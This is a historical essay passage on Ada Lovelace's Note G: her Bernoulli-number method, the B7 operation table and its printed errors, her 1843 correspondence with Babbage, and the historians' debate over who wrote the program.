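The engine could still produce results that people did not already know. In Note F, Lovelace had suggested inventing an arbitrary law for a series and setting the engine to work on it, to get numbers nobody would otherwise have thought to obtain. She did not expect much practical use from this and called it "a kind of philosophical amusement". Her limit was that the rules had to come from people. On this reading, the music in Note A is consistent with Note G, since the engine could compose a new piece only by following rules of harmony that somebody had put on the cards.

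She also expected the engine to advance mathematics indirectly, because people would have to rearrange formulas into a form it could use and would see the subject in new ways as they did so.

### Bernoulli numbers

For her main example, Lovelace chose the Bernoulli numbers, which take their name from the Swiss mathematician Jakob Bernoulli. He came across them in the formulas for sums of powers. For squares and fourth powers, the formulas are:

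1² + 2² + … + n² = n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6

1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + n⁴ = n⁵/5 + n⁴/2 + n³/3 − n/30

The fractions in the last terms, 1/6 and −1/30, are the first two numbers in Lovelace's sequence, B1 and B3. The sums of sixth and eighth powers give B5 and B7. (Mathematicians now call these four numbers B2, B4, B6 and B8.)

Lovelace defined them through a series instead:

x/(eˣ − 1) = 1 − x/2 + B1·x²/2 + B3·x⁴/(2·3·4) + B5·x⁶/(2·3·4·5·6) + …

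If you multiply both sides by (eˣ − 1)/x, which is the series 1 + x/2 + x²/(2·3) + …, the left side becomes 1. Everything on the right except the 1 must therefore cancel, so the coefficient of each power of x is zero. Taking the coefficient of x²ⁿ and multiplying it by 2·3·…·2n gives the relation she used:

0 = A0 + A1·B1 + A3·B3 + A5·B5 + … + B(2n−1)

Here A0 is −½·(2n − 1)/(2n + 1), A1 is 2n/2, and A3 is 2n(2n − 1)(2n − 2)/(2·3·4). A5 continues the pattern, with two more factors above the line and two more below. Each time n goes up by one, the relation brings in one new Bernoulli number, which you can work out from the earlier ones:

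| n | The relation | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/6 + B1 = 0 | B1 = 1/6 |
| 2 | −3/10 + 2·(1/6) + B3 = 0 | B3 = −1/30 |
| 3 | −5/14 + 3·(1/6) + 5·(−1/30) + B5 = 0 | B5 = 1/42 |
| 4 | −7/18 + 4·(1/6) + 14·(−1/30) + (28/3)·(1/42) + B7 = 0 | B7 = −1/30 |

Lovelace mentioned several simpler ways to calculate the numbers. She chose this one to show what the engine could do, not for "simplicity or facility of computation."

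### The table for B7

The large table at the end of Note G covers the last of these cases, n = 4. Each row is one operation. The first six columns give its number, its kind, the Variables it acts on, the Variables that receive the result, any change in their values, and the result as a formula. The other seventeen represent columns of the engine and show how the numbers on them change. V1 to V3 hold the data, V4 to V13 are working Variables, and V21 to V24 are for the Bernoulli numbers.

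At the start V1 = 1, V2 = 2 and V3 = n = 4. V21, V22 and V23 hold B1, B3 and B5, which the engine would already have calculated, and the other columns are at zero. These are the first twelve operations, with the values they produce and with a mistake in operation 4 corrected:

| No. | Operation | Result goes to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V2 × V3 | V4, V5 and V6 | 8 |
| 2 | V4 − V1 | V4 | 7 |
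| 3 | V5 + V1 | V5 | 9 |
| 4 | V4 ÷ V5 | V11 | 7/9 |
| 5 | V11 ÷ V2 | V11 | 7/18 |
| 6 | V13 − V11 | V13 | −7/18 (A0) |
| 7 | V3 − V1 | V10 | 3 |
| 8 | V2 + V7 | V7 | 2 |
| 9 | V6 ÷ V7 | V11 | 4 (A1) |
| 10 | V21 × V11 | V12 | 2/3 (A1·B1) |
| 11 | V12 + V13 | V13 | 5/18 |
| 12 | V10 − V1 | V10 | 2 |

V13 holds the running total, and V10 counts the terms left to add. Operation 6 makes a negative number by subtracting from an empty column, and operation 8 copies the 2 from V2 by adding it to an empty column.

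The engine then goes through operations 13 to 23 twice, once for each remaining term:

| No. | Operation | Result goes to | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | V6 − V1 | V6 | 7 | 5 |
| 14 | V1 + V7 | V7 | 3 | 5 |
| 15 | V6 ÷ V7 | V8 | 7/3 | 1 |
| 16 | V8 × V11 | V11 | 28/3 | 14 |
| 17 | V6 − V1 | V6 | 6 | 4 |
| 18 | V1 + V7 | V7 | 4 | 6 |
| 19 | V6 ÷ V7 | V9 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| 20 | V9 × V11 | V11 | 14 (A3) | 28/3 (A5) |
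| 21 | V22 × V11, then V23 × V11 | V12 | −7/15 (A3·B3) | 2/9 (A5·B5) |
| 22 | V12 + V13 | V13 | −17/90 | 1/30 |
| 23 | V10 − V1 | V10 | 1 | 0 |

Each new multiplier is the previous one times two fractions. A3, for instance, is A1 × 7/3 × 6/4. The engine makes these fractions by lowering the number on V6 and raising the number on V7, one step at a time.

When the counter reaches zero, V13 holds 1/30, the sum of every term in the relation except B7. Operation 24 should subtract this from the zero on V24, which gives B7 = −1/30. Operation 25 adds 1 to V3, making n = 5, so the engine can return to operation 1 and start on B9. The 25 rows therefore describe 36 operations.

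Lovelace printed the repeated group only once, with a line of text below it to indicate that a repetition follows. A long brace marks operations 13 to 23, and two shorter ones inside it mark 13 to 16 and 17 to 20. The historian Thomas Misa (2022), in *Comment on: "Was Ada Lovelace Actually the First Programmer?"*, says the printed table clearly shows two nested loops. The two shorter groups follow the same pattern, but Lovelace wrote both out in full because one uses V8 and the other V9. She describes a clearer case of nesting in her text, where the cycle of operations 13 to 23 sits inside a larger cycle that produces one Bernoulli number after another. Each new number needs one more repetition of the inner cycle than the last.

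Operations 7, 12 and 23 also serve as tests. If operation 7 leaves zero on V10, then n = 1 and the engine should go straight to operation 24. If operation 12 leaves zero, then n = 2 and the engine should do the same. Calculating B1 therefore uses nine operation cards, and calculating B3 uses fourteen. Every later number uses the same twenty-five, "however great n may be".

### The errors in the printed table

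Operation 4 appears in the 1843 table as V5 ÷ V4, which is 9/7 instead of 7/9. This makes A0 equal to −9/14, and the total on V13 becomes:

−9/14 + 2/3 − 7/15 + 2/9 = −139/630

This error makes B7 come out as 139/630, or about 0.22, instead of −1/30, even if everything else is right. The results column in the same row has the correct fraction, (2n − 1)/(2n + 1), so Lovelace knew what the operation should produce. Two-Bit History suggests that the typesetter may have made the mistake.

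Operation 24 should subtract V13 from V24, but the table adds them, which would make B7 equal to +1/30. With both errors left in, the answer is −139/630.

Lovelace wrote that the table showed only the size of the Bernoulli numbers and that the engine would "of course" bring out their signs correctly. She meant the engine to work through the whole sequence, so this does not excuse the missing minus sign, as it might if B7 were the only number wanted. With operation 24 as printed, the engine would store B1 as −1/6. In the next round, the total would be −3/10 − 1/3 = −19/30 instead of 1/30, so the second number would be wrong in size.

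Sufrin corrected both operations, ran the method on an emulation of the engine, and found that it worked. He thought Lovelace would soon have noticed the mistakes if she could have run it on a machine. The programmer Greg Alt also corrected both operations in his blog post *Part 6: Computing the Bernoulli Numbers to an Indefinite Extent*. He got as far as B25 when he started from n = 3, but got nonsense when he started from n = 1. His version left out the exits after operations 7 and 12, which Lovelace explained in her text but did not put in the table.

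### Why the table is called a trace

The University of Oxford's *Ada Lovelace* (2020), which gives a modern version of the calculation, describes the original as "more of a trace than an actual listing". A listing contains the instructions, whereas a trace records what happens when a machine follows them. Lovelace's table shows the contents of the engine's columns step by step for one value of n, and the cards would not carry any of these results. *The First Computer Program* (2023) makes the same distinction about a table Babbage drew up in 1837 for solving a pair of equations, since his cards would have held only the operations and the columns to use.

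Lovelace described the conditions for repeating operations 13 to 23 in the text of Note G, although the same University of Oxford page says she did not. She explained there that V10 "always decides which of two courses the succeeding processes are to follow". She did not describe any card that would make the engine act on the decision. It is unclear whether Babbage ever designed one for users of the machine. Sufrin quotes the historian Allan Bromley, who found no sign of one in Babbage's notebooks on his later designs, from 1857 to 1870.

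Operation 21 has a similar gap. It has to take its number from V22 the first time and V23 the second, moving along one column at each repetition. Lovelace said this was "easily provided for" in arranging the variable cards, but did not explain how. Sufrin points out that the engine in the Notes had no way to calculate which column to use.

Still, she meant the table to stand for more than one calculation. She wrote that she was singling out B7 from a series that the engine would compute "to an indefinite extent". In the University of Oxford's recording of his talk (2015), Sufrin calls the table "a scheme for a sequence of programs", each of which produces the next Bernoulli number. Lovelace also gave the order of operations for any number after B3, which in the simpler notation of Note E is:

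(1…7), (8…12), (n − 2)(13…23), (24, 25)

For B7, n − 2 is 2, which gives the two repetitions in the table. Note G therefore contains the general method, but a reader has to put it together from the table, the text and this formula.

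## Who did the work in 1843, her later projects and her reputation

Lovelace wrote most of the Notes at Ockham in the summer of 1843, while Babbage was in London. They met at her house in St James's Square to go over problems and proofs, but otherwise they worked by letter, sometimes writing more than once a day. Many of these letters survive and are the best evidence of who did what.

### The letters of June and July 1843

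In the letters that Fuegi and Francis print, Babbage and Lovelace corrected each other. On 30 June Babbage wrote that he was delighted with Note D and would make one small change. On 2 July he told Lovelace that she had misunderstood the variable cards. One card could make several columns receive the same number, but it could not make more than one give off a number, because the mill could not take in two at once. She answered the same day that she had never supposed it could and could not find the idea anywhere in what she had written.

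Babbage also said in his letter that he was reluctant to part with Note A, which he called "admirable and philosophic", and he begged Lovelace not to alter it. He added that the more he read her Notes, "the more surprised I am at them". He would have had little reason to be surprised if she had only been writing up his ideas.

Lovelace then found a mistake in the last Note and told Babbage that "you and I between us have made a mess of it". They had assumed in their draft that the engine could reuse the variable cards as well as the operation cards when it repeated operations 13 to 23. But she had shown in Note D that every operation needs its own variable cards, whether or not it belongs to a cycle. She sent a replacement passage. Babbage seems to have agreed, since he wrote in a short note that week, "Right about Card requiring new Variable."

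In another letter, probably from the same day, she had settled on a compromise in which the variable cards would repeat too, with a few exceptions. One of these must be operation 21. She told Babbage that by writing "easily provided for" in Note G she had deliberately avoided saying whether the exceptions would need extra cards, and she thought she had done this "admirably and diplomatically".

Lovelace chose the Bernoulli numbers. She wrote to Babbage that she wanted an example of something the engine could work out before any human had done so, and asked him, "Give me the necessary data & formulae." Babbage already believed that the engine could calculate these numbers and had discussed it in a letter to the German scientist Alexander von Humboldt. Fuegi and Francis think she knew this.

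A transcription titled *Yet another Lovelace letter* dates her request to Monday 10 July, as do Fuegi and Francis. But Fuegi and Francis also give 4 July as the date of her letter about operations 13 to 23, which are part of the Bernoulli table. She could not have been correcting the cards for a calculation she had not yet proposed. Lovelace often put only the day of the week on her letters, so at least one of these two has probably been assigned to the wrong week. It is therefore unclear how much she had done before she received Babbage's formulas.

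Lovelace found the work hard. In a letter quoted by Freiberger (2015) in *Analysing Ada, continued*, she complained of having got into "so amazing a quagmire and botheration with these Numbers" that she could not finish that day and was going out riding instead. In the letter that Fuegi and Francis date to 2 July, she told Babbage that he would admire "the Table and Diagram extremely". She had drawn it in pencil, and her husband was inking it over.

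By the end of July Lovelace was losing patience with Babbage. The beginning of Note G, including the table, had gone missing, either at his house or at the printer's, and she expected to have to write it again. She called him "a little harum-scarum". She clearly regarded the text as hers. In another letter she complained that he had changed words in her manuscript and "utterly muddled the sense", and asked him not to alter any of her corrections.

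### The August quarrel

Babbage wanted the journal to print Lovelace's paper with a long statement, which he would not sign, about how badly the government had treated him. When this failed, he asked her to withdraw the paper. She refused on 6 August. She wrote that withdrawing it would be dishonourable and that she would not support him in acting on principles that were "not only wrong in themselves, but suicidal".

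Babbage replied two days later that she had done him an injustice. He said he had wanted her to ask the editor to release her from their agreement, not to break it. On the same day, Lovelace told her mother that Babbage was one of the most "impracticable, selfish, and intemperate persons" one could deal with.

Wheatstone and the geologist Charles Lyell agreed with her that another attack on the government would not help Babbage. He published his statement in a different magazine a few weeks later. The paper had been published by 25 August, when Wheatstone wrote to Lovelace that the printer had sent the new issue to her London house.

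### Babbage's recollection

Babbage gave his own account in his 1864 memoirs, twelve years after Lovelace's death. *Reading Note G*, an article in Digital Humanities Quarterly, quotes it at length. Babbage recalled that he had suggested several examples for the Notes, "but the selection was entirely her own". He said she also did the algebra for them, except for the Bernoulli numbers, which he had offered to do "to save Lady Lovelace the trouble". She sent his work back because she had found "a grave mistake" in it, though nobody knows what the mistake was.

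This fits her request for formulas. But the algebra produces only the relation between one Bernoulli number and the earlier ones. To turn that relation into the table, somebody had to choose a column for each number, find a way to make each multiplier from the one before, add a counter, and arrange the operations so that one group could repeat. Babbage did not say who did this. He called his own part "algebraic working out", which could be stretched to include this work but would not usually mean it.

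Lovelace's letter about the pencil drawing is evidence that she made the table, and her letters about the cards show that she understood how it worked. But she could have drawn it up from a sketch by Babbage. Neither his recollection nor these letters establish who first divided the calculation into operations.

### Historians who credit Babbage

The strongest denials of Lovelace's part came after Stein's biography of 1985. Bromley, the first person to decipher Babbage's drawings of the engine, had been fairly neutral about her in 1982. In 1990 he wrote that there was no evidence that she had ever prepared a program for the engine, and that her letters to Babbage showed "she did not have the knowledge to do so". In the same year another historian of the engines, Bruce Collier, called her "the most overrated figure in the history of computing", as Rice reports in *An Enchantress of Number?*

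Hollings and colleagues trace Bromley's change of mind to Stein's low opinion of Lovelace's mathematics. Their own work on Lovelace's lessons with De Morgan removes much of the basis for that opinion. Lovelace could therefore have written the mathematics in the Notes, but this doesn't show that she did so alone.

The letters Bromley cited also weaken his argument. In them, Lovelace corrected a passage about how the cards would work, and Babbage apparently told her she was right. She depended on him for facts about a machine that existed only in his drawings, but she could reason about it once she had those facts.

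Swade argues more carefully that it is "understandable but wrong" to call Lovelace the first programmer, because Babbage had devised the techniques and examples much earlier and then suggested or supplied them to her. Herbert Bruderer, a historian of technology, quotes Swade in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM and agrees with him. Bruderer concludes that the Bernoulli program was probably Babbage's and that people celebrate Lovelace "unjustly" for it. He says that archive documents show this, but he does not cite one that contains the Bernoulli calculation.

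There is much better evidence that Babbage had written other programs first. Rojas, in *The First Computer Program*, counts 26 examples that Babbage wrote between 1836 and 1841. The one that Babbage numbered "No. 1", dated 4 August 1837, solves a pair of equations:

ax + by + c = 0

dx + ey + f = 0

(Babbage wrote a′, b′ and c′ for d, e and f.) The solution for x is (bf − ce)/(ae − bd). Babbage put the six coefficients, a to f, on columns v1 to v6 and calculated x in seven operations:

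| No. | Operation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v7 = v5 × v1 | ae |
| 2 | v1′ = v5 × v3 | ce |
| 3 | v3′ = v2 × v4 | bd |
| 4 | v2′ = v2 × v6 | bf |
| 5 | v4′ = v2′ − v1′ | bf − ce |
| 6 | v1″ = v7 − v3′ | ae − bd |
| 7 | v3″ = v4′ ÷ v1″ | x |

The engine reset each column to zero when reading it, so the mill had to keep e after operation 1 to use it again in operation 2. A second version of the table also includes the steps for finding y, which brings the total to thirteen.

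Babbage's table has a row for each operation and shows the changing contents of the columns, like the table in Note G. He also added a mark to a column's name each time the engine put a new result on it, so v1″ is the third number to appear on column 1. Lovelace's small numbers in Note D serve the same purpose. Babbage had therefore used both the layout and the idea behind the notation six years before the Notes.

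Rojas concludes that the first computer program cannot be one of those published in 1843. If tables like these count as programs, he is right. But he does not say who wrote the Bernoulli table, and the 1837 example lacks the repeated group of operations that is the most interesting feature of Note G.

### Misa's case for Lovelace

In a 2016 chapter, which Bruderer quotes, Misa argued that even if Babbage gave Lovelace the formulas and helped with the derivation, turning them into an algorithm "remains Ada's achievement, as the letters clearly indicate". He pointed out that Menabrea's paper contained nothing like the loops in her table. In the same chapter, he called the Notes the product of "an intense intellectual collaboration".

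In his 2022 reply to Bruderer, Misa held to this view but agreed that "first programmer" was unhelpful, because the idea of programming a computer came decades later. He also wrote that questions like this depend on professional judgment and not on "neat proof or polling".

The word "clearly" is too strong, since Lovelace could have been working from an outline by Babbage. But the surviving letters support Misa's view better than Bruderer's. They show her drawing the table, struggling with the numbers and changing the account of the cards, and nobody in this dispute has produced a draft of the table by Babbage.

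Note A is less disputed. Swade, who denies that Lovelace was the first programmer, told Fuegi and Francis that Babbage's engines were "all bound by number", while she saw that numbers could stand for other things, such as letters or musical notes. He thinks she deserves her reputation as a visionary for this.

### The misprint she translated

Stein thought that one word in Lovelace's translation was "perhaps the most telling" evidence against her mathematics. Menabrea had discussed a product of fractions that approaches π as n, and with it the number of factors, increases. The engine could never finish multiplying infinitely many factors, but someone who had foreseen the case of an infinite n could give it a card that put π directly on the correct column.

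The printer had set *cos.*, the abbreviation for cosine, instead of *cas*, the French for "case". Lovelace translated this literally, so in her version somebody foresees "the cos of" an infinite n. The phrase is meaningless, and the example does not involve cosines. Stein took it as a sign that Lovelace had not understood what she was translating.

Rice answers that Lovelace was generally a poor proofreader. She also missed "calculaiton" in the same passage and the misprinting of her own initials as "A. L. L." at the end of the paper. Babbage and Wheatstone read the paper closely but did not catch the mistake, and neither did Hartree or Turing a century later. Nobody corrected it in print until 1953.

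Rice is right that one missed misprint is weak evidence of incompetence. His comparison with the other readers is less convincing, because they could have noticed the misprint without mentioning it, and a translator has to decide what each word means. Lovelace probably translated that sentence without following it. But we can infer little from this about whether she understood the much harder mathematics in Note G, where she had to follow the argument to correct it.

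### Her later projects

Lovelace had hoped to go on working on the engine. On 14 August 1843, during the quarrel, she asked Babbage whether he would give all his attention to the machine itself and let her and others manage the business of getting it built. His friends would have to approve the terms, and she would first have to bring him a definite proposal within a year or two. The next day she told her mother that she did not expect him ever to finish it unless somebody had "a strong co-ercive influence over him".

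Babbage wrote in the margin of her letter, "Saw AAL this morning and refused all the conditions." They soon made up, and on 12 September he called her "my fair Interpretess".

In 1844 she planned a "Calculus of the Nervous System", a mathematical description of how the brain works. She also approached the physicist Michael Faraday, hoping to work with him. Neither plan led to a publication. She added mathematical footnotes to a paper on climate and farming that her husband published in 1848.

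She had expected to do much more. After the Notes appeared, she wrote that her father could never have been "such a Poet as I shall be an Analyst", meaning a mathematician.

### Her reputation

People praised the Notes at once. Faraday told Babbage that the paper was beyond him, and Babbage told Faraday that Lovelace was an "Enchantress" who had grasped the most abstract of sciences with a force that few men could match. According to *Reading Note G*, Babbage wrote to her son in 1857 that she had given the only comprehensive view of the engine's powers that any mathematician had yet expressed. Her obituaries praised her mathematics, and the *Examiner* called her understanding "thoroughly masculine".

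Few people read the paper, however, and nobody reprinted it until 1889, when Babbage's son Henry included it in a collection of writings on the engines. The Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree found this book at the beginning of the computer age. In 1949 he wrote that some of Lovelace's comments sounded "remarkably modern" and that she must have been "a mathematician of some ability".

Alan Turing read Hartree's book and in 1950 discussed Lovelace's remark that the engine could not originate anything. He called it "Lady Lovelace's Objection" to the idea of thinking machines and took it to mean that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that computers do surprise people and that Lovelace had no evidence that a machine could think.

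B. V. Bowden reprinted the whole paper in 1953, in a book of essays on computing, and called Lovelace "a mathematician of great competence". Doris Langley Moore wrote the first full-length biography in the 1970s and, according to *Reading Note G*, called her the first computer programmer. The US Department of Defense named a programming language Ada in 1979. Stein's 1985 biography argued that Lovelace's achievement did not deserve its fame. It persuaded several historians but did little to slow the growth of her popular reputation.

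By 2015 some writers were making much larger claims about Lovelace. One book said she had foreseen music on CDs, and the journalist Walter Isaacson suggested that the modern technology industry might not exist without her. In "Innovators Assemble" (*Communications of the ACM*, 2015), the historians Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley objected that imagining something is different from causing it, and that historians had found no substantial influence of Babbage on the people who designed the first computers.

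Isaacson's best candidate was Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I and liked to praise Babbage. But when Aiken proposed his machine in 1937, he had read only brief and partly wrong accounts of Babbage's machines. He learned about Lovelace's work some years later. Grace Hopper, who oversaw the programming of Aiken's machine, said she did not know of Lovelace's work until "10 or 15 years later".

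Fuegi and Francis had pointed to another link through the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, who came across descriptions of Babbage's designs in a patent search in 1937. This is not evidence of influence either, because inventors search patents for earlier versions of something they have already thought of.

Haigh and Priestley still thought Lovelace deserved attention. They singled out the line in which she gave the order of operations for every Bernoulli number, and called it a neglected parallel to later attempts to describe computations in abstract notation. They thought her suggestion about music belonged to her own time. Philosophers had connected mathematics and music since Plato, and she had discussed the subject with De Morgan. A reply in Communications of the ACM asked why so many women in computing look to her as a model when most people know so little about what she did.

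Britain put her picture in every new passport from 2015 to 2020 and on a £2 coin in 2023. The paper is now easy to find. *Ada's Legacy*, the 2016 collection that contains Misa's chapter, reprints all of it with a facsimile of the table, and Project Gutenberg released a free transcription of Menabrea's paper and her Notes in January 2025.
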